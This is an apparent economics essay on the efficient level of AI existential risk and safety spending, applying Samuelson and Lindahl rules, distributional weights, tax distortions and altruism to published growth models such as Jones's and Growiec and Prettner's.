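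Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also draws them at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the draws, where the risk is small or spending does little to lower it. These figures are the same in the January 2025 draft and the March version. The published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

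The baseline figure, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, is too high for a risk of 1%. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending comes to $134,000 per person. Jones calculates that removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, and this spending removes a third of it. The error comes from mismatched units. A V of 180 means that a life is worth 180 times one year's consumption, but the spending lasts ten years, and a life is worth only 18 times ten years' consumption. When the cost of all ten years is counted, the first dollar of baseline spending buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

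Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. Because δ and V are multiplied together, a V that is ten times too large has the same effect as a risk that is ten times too large. Spending 15.8% of GDP is therefore optimal for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% that Jones calculates for a risk of 0.5% is optimal for a risk of 5%. These risks match the median estimates of existential risk in a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Jones cites. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The random draws contain the same error in V, so the true share with zero spending is larger than a third.

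The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the size of the risk. For a risk of 10%, the corrected optimum falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk instead of half. The optimum also falls from 15.8% to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, because additional spending achieves too little. If it would eliminate 80%, the optimum is 12.5%, because a smaller amount is enough.

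Population still matters here, but this is hard to see because Jones measures effectiveness relative to GDP. A safety project with a fixed cost takes a smaller share of GDP in a larger economy, so "a year's GDP" buys more safety when more people contribute.

### Why Growiec and Prettner get a much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures. In one, humans keep making the important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI that can do all human work takes over those decisions. If its goals fit human welfare, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, roughly as fast as computing hardware has improved. If they do not, everyone dies at once. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner should choose the second future only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, which is a misprint.)

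This is much stricter than Jones's 4.9%, even though a lower γ and faster growth should both make people more willing to take the risk. The main reason is that the two models value life differently. Jones adds a constant to the utility function so that v is 6 today, in line with the VSL. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence, the least a person can live on, and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000 a year.

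The table shows the value of life this assumption implies and how the cutoffs would change with Jones's v of 6. Growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3% throughout.

| γ | v in Growiec and Prettner | Their cutoff | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

A v of 430 implies that a year of life is worth about $20 million, whereas the VSL implies $250,000. Nobody behaves as if a year were worth $20 million. With subsistence at $1,000 a year and γ = 1.5, v would be about 12 and the cutoff would be about 9%. The table also shows why risk aversion affects Growiec and Prettner's results so strongly. When they raise γ, the value of life rises too, whereas Jones changes γ while holding today's value of life fixed.

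Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay are more robust, because they use log utility, for which v is 11. They consider a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately and a further 1% chance that an AI that starts with good goals becomes lethal after 50 years. They find that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both dangers. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 25%. Setting v to 6 would lower the smallest of these estimates from 12% to about 7.5%, which is still a lot of money.

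The efficient amount to spend on a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it, as well as on what people would pay to remove it completely. A household willing to pay $5,000 to be rid of damp shouldn't give $5,000 to a builder who can't fix it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their figures show that success would be worth a lot, but the conclusion also requires that additional spending would reduce the risk, which their model does not address.

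An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), suggests a reason for low spending. It argues that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient. Someone who doubts that humanity has a long future gives less weight to later benefits, including those of preventing extinction. A greater threat can therefore weaken the incentive to reduce it. If this is right, low spending on safety does not show that people consider the danger small. It also means that the discount rate and the level of risk, which the growth models usually set separately, may depend on each other.

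### Growth and danger without AI

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. With a γ just above 1, AI growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%. In another case, it becomes best not to run the AI at all. The change matters less if AI growth is 30%, because people are so rich by the time they switch the AI off that further growth of 2% a year adds little.

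Houlden also considers a pause before deployment, during which safety research lowers the yearly risk. A six-month pause that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest welfare gain is 3.27%. In the other cases, the welfare lost to delayed growth exceeds the gain from added safety. The original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only under similarly narrow conditions when the planner can choose the length of the pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code for that exercise had made it stop at a local optimum rather than the global one. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in more cases. The correction did not cover the results for the six-month pause or for growth without AI.

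Safety research during a pause lowers the future marginal rate of transformation (MRT), so each unit of growth comes with less risk. Society gives up output while it waits, and this loss is largest when growth under AI would be fast and people discount the future heavily.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which standing still is perfectly safe, because a society without advanced AI still has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total risk over time by bringing forward technical solutions and by making people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both output and safety, so nobody needs compensation. The Samuelson rule becomes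 useful only above that rate, where further growth adds to the risk.

### Measured and guessed inputs

The value of life has the best evidence behind it, but the remaining uncertainty still affects the results. With the consumption figure from Jones's 2025 paper, v is about 4.5 instead of 6. In the simple model with γ = 2 and a risk of 1% a year, the lower value raises the efficient total risk from 4% to nearly 7%. With log utility and a risk of 2% a year, the AI should now run for five years, at a total risk of almost 10%, instead of staying off.

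The VSL also leaves something out. It measures what people would pay to avoid their own deaths, so Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents all future lives. Jones's 2025 paper includes a case with one future generation, as large as today's population, whose lives are each worth twice as much as the remaining life of an average American. This triples what is at stake and raises optimal spending in the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. (With the units corrected, these are again the answers for a risk of 10%.)

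There is also evidence on γ, but economists get it from decisions about things like work and saving. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2, which they take to cover the reasonable estimates, and most of the estimates they cite are above 1. The growth models assume that the same number describes how people feel about a chance of extinction, which Growiec and Prettner call "uncharted territory". This makes the evidence weak for an important input, since raising γ from 1 to 2 changes the efficient risk by a factor of eight in Jones's simple model.

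The growth rates these models use for AI are forecasts. Jones chose a deliberately optimistic 10%, and Growiec and Prettner arrive at 20% to 30% by assuming that the economy will eventually grow as fast as its computing hardware. When γ is well above 1, the choice between these rates makes little difference to the risk cutoffs, because people soon approach the ceiling on utility at any of them.

The risk itself is closer to a guess. Growiec and Prettner list prominent researchers' estimates of the total risk, which range from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. The one-off cutoffs can be calculated without knowing the actual risk, but using them still requires comparing them with it. The effectiveness of safety spending is the least understood input. Jones lets the share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate take any value from 0% to 99% with equal probability, which reflects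 a lack of evidence. Research on what safety spending has achieved so far would narrow the range of efficient spending more than further work on the utility function.

These models mostly leave out differences between people. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is unclear how to combine different attitudes to risk. They also warn that the decision to deploy AI may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to gamble, and suggest that values of γ of 1 or less partly reflect this. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) separates ordinary households from the owners of private AI companies. In its model, a sudden leap in AI either kills everyone or shifts a larger share of total consumption to the owners. Households can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in the private ones, so they can only partly insure themselves. The model is about share prices and does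 not calculate an efficient level of risk. But if households' share of consumption shrinks faster than the economy grows, they end up poorer even if the AI is safe, and they would need compensation for that loss as well as for the risk of death.

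## How distribution, taxes and membership change the answer

The Samuelson rule gives one efficient level of catastrophe risk when people are identical, but usually a whole range when they differ, because each person's MRS depends on how much they have to spend. When Dina, Emil and Flora had incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $140,000 and the risk was 1% a year, the efficient period of AI use was 15 years, with a total risk of 14%. If they shared the same $200,000 equally but kept their own attitudes to risk, the weighted mean of v would start at 6.7 instead of 8.5, and the efficient period would rise to 33 years, with a total risk of 28%. If Flora had nearly all the income, it would be efficient never to switch the AI on. If Dina had 90% of it and Emil most of the rest, it would be efficient to run the AI for 48 years. Every period between zero and 48 years is efficient for some division of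 the $200,000.

Musgrave hoped that one branch of government could allocate resources while another distributed income, each assuming that the other did its job properly. Bergstrom points out that the allocation branch still needs to know what the distribution branch is doing. The same problem affects a diagram that Howard Bowen published in 1943, which stacks everyone's MRS curves and puts the efficient amount where the total meets the MRT. Bergstrom calls it "generally illegal", since nobody can draw a person's MRS curve without assuming something about that person's private consumption.

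### When there is only one efficient level

Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, identify the preferences for which the efficient amount does not depend on who has the income. Under some regularity conditions, it must be possible to write each person's utility as

Uᵢ = A(Y) · Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y)

where Xᵢ is the person's private consumption and Y is the amount of the public good. The function A has to be the same for everyone, while Bᵢ can differ. Person i's MRS is then [A′(Y)Xᵢ + Bᵢ′(Y)] / A(Y). If Ana gives Ben a dollar, her MRS changes by A′/A in one direction and his by the same amount in the other, so the sum stays the same.

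For catastrophe risk, person i's MRS is vᵢcᵢ / (1 − p), where vᵢcᵢ is the dollar value of a year of their life. The condition therefore requires this value to rise linearly with consumption, with the same slope for everyone. Jones's utility functions do not satisfy it. With log utility, an extra dollar of consumption raises the value of a year of life by $7 for a person with average consumption and by $7.70 for a person with twice the average. With γ = 2, the figures are $13 and $27. Because the increase is larger at higher consumption, moving income from rich to poor lowers the total compensation people need, so a more equal society of otherwise similar people should accept more risk.

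The utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ) does satisfy the condition, provided everyone has the same γ below 1 and there is no added constant. It makes v equal to 1/(1 − γ) at every income, so a γ of 5/6 gives the usual v of 6. But because v doesn't rise as people get richer, society in Jones's simple model should either use AI forever or never start.

Economists often use an even simpler case, quasilinear utility, in which a person's MRS does not depend on wealth. Bergstrom notes that this implies rich and poor communities would choose the same public services, which they do not. Kleinberg, Ma and Weiss (2012), in *On strong independence of allocative efficiency from distribution*, consider a stricter kind of independence and find that it requires everyone to have the same utility function, A(Y) · Xᵢ. If preferences differ, some redistributions may make the outcome inefficient. A planner therefore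 has to know or assume an income distribution before the rule gives a definite answer for catastrophe risk.

### Weights for rich and poor

The plain sum of everyone's MRS gives more weight to the rich, and the differences between countries are large. Treich and Yang cite estimates that the VSL in the United States or Britain can be more than ten times that in a middle-income country such as China, and that the American VSL could be 50 times that of Kenya or Ethiopia. A billion people with a fiftieth of the American VSL would add $200 trillion to the sum, while the 340 million Americans would add $3,400 trillion.

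Distributional weights are meant to correct for this. With log utility, a dollar is worth seven times as much to Dina as to Flora, so a planner who cares equally about their welfare should give Dina's dollars seven times the weight of Flora's. British government guidance explains how analysts can use such weights, and in 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget suggested that American agencies might use them too.

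Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, derive a weighted version of the Samuelson rule. They write it for a public good such as cleaner air. For catastrophe risk it becomes

Σ wᵢ · MRSᵢ = MRT · Σ wᵢsᵢ

where wᵢ is person i's weight and sᵢ is their share of the extra output. Equal weights give back the original rule. The shares matter because a weight applies to a person's gains as well as to their losses. Take weights of 7 for Dina, 3.5 for Emil and 1 for Flora. At a risk of 1% a year, the compensation they need for another year of AI has a weighted value of $26,600. If all incomes grow by 10%, the extra output has a weighted value of $42,000, and the AI should run. If the same $20,000 of output all goes to Flora, its weighted value is only $20,000, and the AI should stay off. The plain sum gives the same answer in both cases, since $20,000 exceeds $17,000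 whoever receives it.

When incomes grow in proportion, these weights turn the consumption-weighted mean of v into a simple average. The table compares the results.

| Rule | Division of income | Efficient or best period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | As it is | 15 years | 14% |
| Plain or weighted sum | Equal | 33 years | 28% |
| Weighted sum | As it is | 37 years | 31% |

In the last line, the weights more than double the risk, because Dina and Emil care more about income, relative to safety, than Flora does. This may surprise people who think of weights as a way to protect the poor.

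The main argument against weights is that using them can lead to a choice everyone would agree to change. If the three stopped the AI at 36 years instead of 37, Flora would gain the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, and Dina and Emil would lose about $31,000 between them. Flora could pay them to stop, and all three would be better off. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who supports a project for the sake of fairness when it fails the unweighted test. They have to argue that transfers of money could not achieve the same fairness at a lower cost. This is a strong argument if the transfers will happen. If they will not, the unweighted sum still counts a dollar lost by Dina the same as a dollar gained by Flora, which is hard to defend as neutral.

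### One VSL for everyone

Governments often take the simpler approach of using the same VSL for everybody. Hahn and Muller ask how this changes the amount of a public good when the true VSLs differ. In their model, a poor group of n₁ people has a lower VSL than a rich group of n₂ people, and the planner gives the poor a weight of w₁ and the rich a weight of w₂. A planner who replaces both VSLs with the midpoint between them provides more of the public good if w₁n₁ exceeds w₂n₂, and less if it is smaller. The sizes of the groups matter because the midpoint doesn't depend on them. If the planner instead uses the average over the whole population, the planner provides more if the poor have the higher weight.

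Using the average VSL can help or hurt the poor, depending on their share of the cost. In Hahn and Muller's numerical example, there is one person in each group, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and the poor person pays 15% of the cost. The planner provides 4.1 units with the true VSLs and 5.2 with the average. The poor person would choose 6.7, so the average VSL is better for them, even though it values their safety at more than they would pay themselves. If they paid half the cost, they would want only 2 units. The planner would then provide 2.4 units with the true VSLs and 3 with the average, so the average VSL would make them worse off.

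People pay for AI safety mostly through lost growth, so each person's share of the cost is the share of that growth they would have received. If most of the gains would go to the owners of AI companies, caution costs the poor little, and they would benefit from a common VSL. If AI would bring cheap medicine and rising wages to poor countries, a common VSL could impose more caution on them than they would choose.

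### Without ideal taxes

Treich and Yang examine what happens to safety spending when a planner cannot set a separate lump-sum tax for each person. In their starkest example, one person has wealth of 1,000 and another has 10, and both have utility of 2√c. With separate taxes, the planner takes 505.9 from the rich person, gives 484.1 to the poor one and spends the remaining 21.8 on safety. With a uniform tax, the planner takes 5.9 from each and spends only 11.8 on safety. Under their survival function, each person then faces a 1.9% risk of death instead of 0.26%.

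Spending falls for two reasons. Without redistribution, average utility is lower, so saving a life adds less to total welfare. A uniform tax also takes more than half of what the poor person has, which hurts them far more than it hurts the rich person. Treich and Yang prove that a uniform tax always leads to less safety than ideal taxes when people differ only in wealth, are averse to risk, and have marginal utility that falls more slowly as they get richer. Most economists accept these assumptions about utility.

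In the same example, a proportional income tax brings safety spending back to 21.8, with the rich person paying 21.6 and the poor one 0.2. This is because square-root utility makes the value of life proportional to consumption, so only total wealth matters. Treich and Yang also try a utility function in which a person's willingness to take a bet of a given size does not change with wealth. For two people with wealth of 2,000 and 500, strong risk aversion leads to spending of 595 with ideal taxes and 306 with an income tax. With much weaker risk aversion, spending is slightly higher with an income tax, at 92 compared with 88 with ideal taxes.

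Another reversal occurs when people have the same wealth but different chances of dying from other causes. If a programme raises everyone's chance of survival by the same amount, a uniform tax can lead to more safety than ideal taxes. Ideal taxes take more from people in greater danger because of the dead-anyway effect. This case matters less for extinction because preventing a catastrophe helps each person in proportion to their chance of surviving everything else. With square-root utility, the two kinds of tax then lead to the same spending.

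Losing ideal transfers has a modest effect for Dina, Emil and Flora. For a planner who counts everyone's utility equally, the best period of AI use rises from 33 years with equal incomes to 37 years without ideal transfers.

Treich and Yang also estimate the effect using American data. For 40-year-olds, they put the VSL of the richest quarter at $14.5 million, and their average implies about $4.9 million for the poorest quarter. Under a uniform tax, the weighted average falls from $9.7 million to $7.8 million. In a simulation of Covid-19 policy with 28 groups by age and income, the best amount of social distancing costs 52% of GDP if the cost is shared ideally, 48% if people pay in proportion to income, and 33% if everyone pays the same amount. These totals are too high to take literally, but the comparison suggests that a roughly proportional tax system comes close to the ideal. Treich and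 Yang conclude that governments should usually lower the VSL somewhat to allow for imperfect taxes, though no general rule requires it.

### The cost of raising a dollar

Taxes also change how much people work. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1947 that the government should count this indirect damage as a cost of public spending, and so should generally stop spending while the last dollar still brings more than a dollar of benefit. Economists call the total cost to the public of raising one more dollar the marginal cost of public funds. The US government's budget office recommended a value of 1.25 in 1992, France uses 1.2, and the European Union uses 1 unless a country has its own guidelines. At 1.25, the last billion dollars that the United States spends on AI safety would have to lower catastrophe risk by 1 in 2.7 million, rather than the 1 in 3.4 million derived earlier.

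Economists disagree about whether to make this adjustment. Usher (2006), in *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified to Account for the Marginal Cost of Public Funds?*, compares three positions. Edgar Browning, like Pigou, would require benefits to exceed costs by a margin. Anthony Atkinson and Nicholas Stern showed in 1974 that the correct margin can be positive or negative, because the public good can affect tax revenue. A new park may reduce revenue by leading people to work less, while a better road may raise it by making them more productive. Louis Kaplow would keep the original Samuelson rule. Usher thinks each position is right in some circumstances. Kaplow's holds, for example, if the government can use personal lump-sum taxes, or if the public good only raises production and taxes affect only the choice between work and leisure. Usher recommends setting one cost of funds for the whole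 government and adjusting each project's benefits for that project's effect on revenue.

This would be a sensible way to treat spending on AI safety. People who expect a long future may save and study more, which would raise tax revenue and offset part of the cost of the tax, but nobody knows how large the effect would be. A marginal cost of public funds below 1 does not guarantee that an income tax will justify more safety spending than ideal taxes would. In one of Treich and Yang's examples, the marginal cost is 0.65, yet the best amount of safety spending is 288 with an income tax and 298 with ideal taxes. The income tax makes people worse off, so their lives add less to the planner's total.

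Edwards (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Rules for Public Good Provision with Distortionary Taxation*, argues that the separate concept is unnecessary. The government can compare the weighted sum of people's willingness to pay with the project's effect on revenue, as long as it measures revenue at prices that reflect each good's social cost.

Society can give up growth without raising a tax, but it needs taxes to compensate people for risk. In one case in *Hedging the Singularity*, transfers are so wasteful that when the government takes 30% of the gains from AI, households receive only 21.9%. Such transfers do households little good at ordinary rates of growth. But after an extreme leap in output, they raise household consumption to 3.5 times its original level, whereas without them it would fall by half. If AI is as productive as its strongest supporters expect, waste in the tax system is therefore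 a weak reason not to compensate the losers.

### Citizens or all of humanity

The Samuelson rule sums the MRS of everyone affected, but governments make the decisions and usually count only their own citizens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing AI developers. In the model, a planner counts the loss from ruin to both developers, while each developer counts only its own. The total grows as the planner includes more people.

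Including foreigners always strengthens the case for safety spending. Suppose the 7.7 billion people outside the United States have an average VSL of $1 million. Adding the Americans' $3.4 quadrillion brings the world total to about $11 quadrillion. The last billion dollars would then be worth spending if it lowered the risk by 1 in 11 million, about a third of the reduction needed when only Americans are counted.

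The acceptable risk from using AI depends on who gets the gains. For Americans with a v of 6 and 10% growth, the limit was a risk of 1.67% a year. If foreigners are exposed to the same risk and receive nothing, including them lowers the limit to 0.5%. If foreign incomes also grow by 10%, including them could raise the limit, because poorer people tend to have a lower v. With log utility, someone who consumes a tenth of the American average has a v of 3.7.

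Jones's utility functions give sensible results for Americans but cannot simply be extended to everyone who shares the risk. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Several billion people live on less, so the function has the absurd implication that their lives are worse than death and that they would benefit from extinction.

### Concern for other people

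People also care whether others live, and surveys suggest they would pay a good deal to protect them. Bergstrom describes a study in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest interviewed people in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a particular hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country. If the Samuelson sum included these amounts in full, the highest acceptable risk for people with a v of 6 would fall from 1.67% to 0.28% a year.

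Bergstrom shows why the sum of benefits often shouldn't include what people would pay for others to benefit. Suppose Alice and Bob can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that Alice values at $100 and a lounge that Bob values at $100, and each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. They should take the flat only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of their private valuations. Including the two $50 amounts raises the total to $300, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split that rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Both are worse off, and each is also sorry that the other is worse off. The $300 total includes their sympathy for each other's pleasure but omits their sympathy for each other's expense.

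The same reasoning applies to compensation for risk. If Ana cares about Ben's welfare as he sees it, a higher risk troubles her on his behalf. Money that fully compensates him also removes that concern, so her altruism adds nothing to the sum.

The result holds only if altruism respects other people's own preferences. Bergstrom also shows that a large project can fail the test based on private valuations and still benefit everyone once their concern for each other is included. For small changes, the test is reliable if preferences and costs are well behaved and no gift of money would please both giver and receiver. If such a gift were possible, even a slightly wasteful project could count as an improvement when combined with it.

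Concern for safety alone is different. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, shows that WTP for other people's safety counts in full if and only if people care about others' safety and are indifferent to everything else that affects their welfare. A simple version with people who are all alike shows how the cases fit together. Suppose that, in total, other people's concern adds a fraction α to the value of each person's safety and a fraction β to the value of each person's consumption. The rule becomes

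[(1 + α) / (1 + β)] · Σ MRSᵢ = MRT

When α equals β, the fraction is 1 and altruism has no effect. When β is zero, α counts in full. If people care more about others' consumption than about others' safety, the fraction is below 1 and the usual VSL is too high. Long makes the same distinction between "safety-focused" and "wealth-focused" altruists in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

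Most people's concern probably lies somewhere in between. Parents want their children to survive whatever they earn, but they also want them to be comfortable. A survey of only what people would pay to protect others from AI cannot measure β, so it cannot show how much of that amount to count. Measuring β would also require asking people how much they care about the growth that others would lose.

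### People who do not exist yet

Future people are hard to include in the Samuelson sum because they cannot pay for safety today or receive compensation for a risk taken before their birth. Extinction would also prevent them from ever existing, and it is unclear whether a person who never exists can count as worse off.

A planner can decide to count future people anyway, with a utility of zero if they are never born. The result again depends on who gets the gains. If AI raises future people's consumption by the same proportion as everyone else's, and this growth would not otherwise happen, both sides of the condition grow together and the efficient period of AI use need not change. But economies also grow without advanced AI, so people born centuries from now might be just as rich if humanity had waited, in which case they would share the danger and gain little. In Jones's case with one future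 generation, which triples what is at stake, if that generation gained nothing, the highest acceptable risk for people with a v of 6 would fall from 1.67% to 0.56% a year.

The value of safety spending depends directly on the number of future people, which could be vast. If a thousand times as many people as there are Americans today were still to be born, and their lives were worth as much, cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $340 trillion, nearly 12 times American GDP. This argument is associated with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on such arguments, because the arguments can demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies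 much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

A government can also account for future people by counting what present citizens would pay on their behalf. Bergstrom's objection to counting altruism is weaker here. Alice had to subtract Bob's rent from his pleasure, but people born in the next century pay nothing for safety measures that taxpayers finance today, so present citizens who care about them have no such cost to subtract. If society gives up growth for safety, however, later generations will bear part of the cost. People who care about their descendants' wealth as well as their survival would have to subtract that loss from what they would pay.

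## Lindahl prices: paying each person to bear the common risk

The Samuelson rule gives an efficient level of risk for each way of dividing income, but it does not settle who should receive the extra output that the risk brings. Erik Lindahl's 1919 theory of taxation suggests one answer. Lindahl wanted people to pay different prices for the same public service, each according to how much they valued a little more of it. With a shared danger, each person instead receives a payment equal to their own MRS for each unit of risk they bear, funded from the extra output.

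### From a shared flat to a shared danger

The flatmates Cecil and Dorothy show how personal prices work for a good. Suppose that space costs $20 a month per square metre. In a flat of 100 square metres, Cecil would pay up to $12 for another square metre and Dorothy up to $8, and both would pay less for each further one. If they split the rent equally, each pays $10 per square metre, so Cecil wants a bigger flat and Dorothy a smaller one. If Cecil pays $12 and Dorothy $8, they both want 100 square metres. Their prices add up to the $20 cost of a square metre, so the flat also satisfies the Samuelson rule. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which people face different prices and ask for the same amount, unlike in a market for bread, where everyone faces the same price and chooses how much to buy.

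Duncan Foley gave the idea its modern form in 1970. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) restates his definition as three conditions. First, everyone can afford the chosen amount at their personal price. Second, nobody would prefer another amount they could afford. Third, a supplier who collects the sum of the personal prices could not make more profit by supplying something else. Foley proved that such an equilibrium exists if preferences are convex and people always want more. The equilibrium is also in the "core", meaning no group could do better by leaving with its share of the resources.

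To adapt the definition to catastrophe risk, let qᵢ be the payment that person i receives per unit of risk, and eᵢ the income they would have without any risk. If person i could choose p for everyone, they would maximise

(1 − p) · uᵢ(eᵢ + qᵢp)

A little more risk costs them uᵢ per unit and brings them (1 − p)uᵢ′qᵢ, so at their preferred level

qᵢ = uᵢ / [(1 − p)uᵢ′] = MRSᵢ

The payments form a Lindahl equilibrium if everyone prefers the same p and the payments per unit add up to the marginal output, Σqᵢ = Y′(p). Replacing each qᵢ with that person's MRS gives the Samuelson rule.

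Bergstrom (1973), in *The Use of Markets to Control Pollution*, describes the equilibrium as a unanimous decision. A public authority sells tickets that allow the holder to pollute, and each citizen receives a fixed share of the revenue. In equilibrium, the shares are set so that everyone wants the authority to sell the same number of tickets. With arbitrary shares, citizens would disagree about the number, and the authority would need a rule such as a majority vote, with no reason to expect an efficient result.

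This outcome is efficient. If some citizens preferred another outcome and nobody liked it less, it would cost those citizens more than their budgets and everyone else at least as much as theirs. The total cost would exceed the sum of all budgets, so the other outcome would use more than the economy has.

### Personal growth rates for Dina, Emil and Flora

If the risk is 1% a year and everyone's income grows by 10% a year, Dina would stop the AI after 70 years, Emil after 40 and Flora at once. The efficient period is 15 years. By then v has risen to 4.5 for Dina, 7.5 for Emil and 11.5 for Flora, so another year of AI costs them δv, or 4.5%, 7.5% and 11.5% of their incomes. These are their Lindahl prices, expressed as personal growth rates. The table gives dollar amounts in thousands a year.

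| | Consumption after 15 years | Personal growth rate | Payment for one more year of AI | Share of payments | Gain if all incomes grow by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 90 | 4.5% | 4.0 | 4.5% | 9.0 |
| Emil | 179 | 7.5% | 13.4 | 15% | 17.9 |
| Flora | 627 | 11.5% | 72.2 | 80.5% | 62.7 |
| Total | 896 | 10% (weighted mean) | 89.6 | 100% | 89.6 |

If these rates apply to any change from 15 years, all three are content to stop there. Dina would be richer if the AI ran for longer, so 4.5% would not be enough for her to accept another year. If it ran for less time, she would need less than 4.5%, so she would not want to give up the last year of growth either. The same is true of Emil and Flora at their own rates. The payments add up to $89,600, which equals what another year of AI produces.

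The three can agree on when to stop without being in a Lindahl equilibrium, which requires payments to match output at the margin as well as in total. Suppose they instead fix personal growth rates from the first day, at 3.4% for Dina, 6.8% for Emil and 11.3% for Flora. All three would then want to stop after about 11.6 years, and their incomes at that point would add up to exactly what the economy produces. But another year of AI would produce only $64,100, and together they would need $66,100 to accept it, so the AI has already run slightly too long. They could all gain from stopping a little earlier and dividing the output differently, even though none of them wants to change the period at the growth rates they face.

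### Paying the richest person most

Flora receives 18 times as much as Dina for the same extra danger, because she is seven times as rich and her v is about 2.6 times as high. The gap could be wider between countries. For an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, an American with a VSL of $10 million would receive $10,000, while a Kenyan with a fiftieth of that VSL would receive $200.

One defence of this result is that Flora doesn't profit from it. Her payment for the last year of AI only cancels the harm, as Dina's does, and if she received less, she would bear a loss so that the other two could gain. Another defence is consistency. Lindahl prices for national defence would charge Flora far more than Dina, because Flora would pay more to be safe, and few people would object to that. If her higher valuation is a good reason to charge her more when the government provides safety, it seems a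 good reason to pay her more when the government takes some away.

But many people want the rich to pay more for defence for a different reason, which is that they can afford it, and that doesn't support paying Flora more for risk. A dollar is worth seven times as much to Dina as to Flora, so a planner who cares equally about both would rather give the money to Dina. More cautious people also receive more, whatever the cause of their caution, which gives people a reason to exaggerate it. And everyone who dies in a catastrophe loses the same thing, their life, so many people would find it insulting to buy one person's consent for $200 and another's for $10,000.

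Equal payments would avoid the insult, but the three would no longer agree. If each received $29,900 for another year of AI, Dina would come out $25,800 ahead and Flora $42,300 behind. Dina and Emil would vote to continue, and Flora would object. Lindahl prices are more convincing as a test of whether everyone could accept a level of risk than as a plan for who should get the money. A government could use them to find the efficient level and then decide on payments for other reasons, although redistribution would shift that level again.

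### Why a market would not stop at the right point

Even with the right personal prices, a market would not produce the efficient level of risk. Suppose a developer keeps all the extra output from AI but, for each year the AI runs, must permanently pay the three people a total of $89,600 a year, the sum of their Lindahl prices at 15 years. If the AI runs for 15 years, the developer owes 15 × $89,600, or $1.34 million a year. The AI has added only $696,000 a year to output, so the developer loses $648,000 a year, more than it would lose by running the AI for any other period. It would break even at about 25 years and earn growing profits after that, so it would either never start the AI or never stop it.

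Prices guide suppliers well when each additional unit brings in less than the one before, because suppliers then expand until the next unit no longer covers its price. This requires output to be concave in the amount of risk. In Jones's model, growth compounds, so output is convex and the developer's profit is lowest where price equals marginal output. Measuring risk by p instead of years does not fix this, because output is also convex in p.

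The flat rate also pays people too much. After 15 years, Flora would receive $1.08 million a year, although $566,000 on top of her original income would make her as well off as at the start. The flat rate would pay her for the early years at the rate she requires for the last one, when she is richer and values her life more. Pollution taxes have a similar problem. According to Page and Ferejohn's *Externalities as Commodities*, F. Trenery Dolbear showed in 1967 that a tax per unit of pollution cannot be expected to be efficient and also compensate the sufferers exactly.

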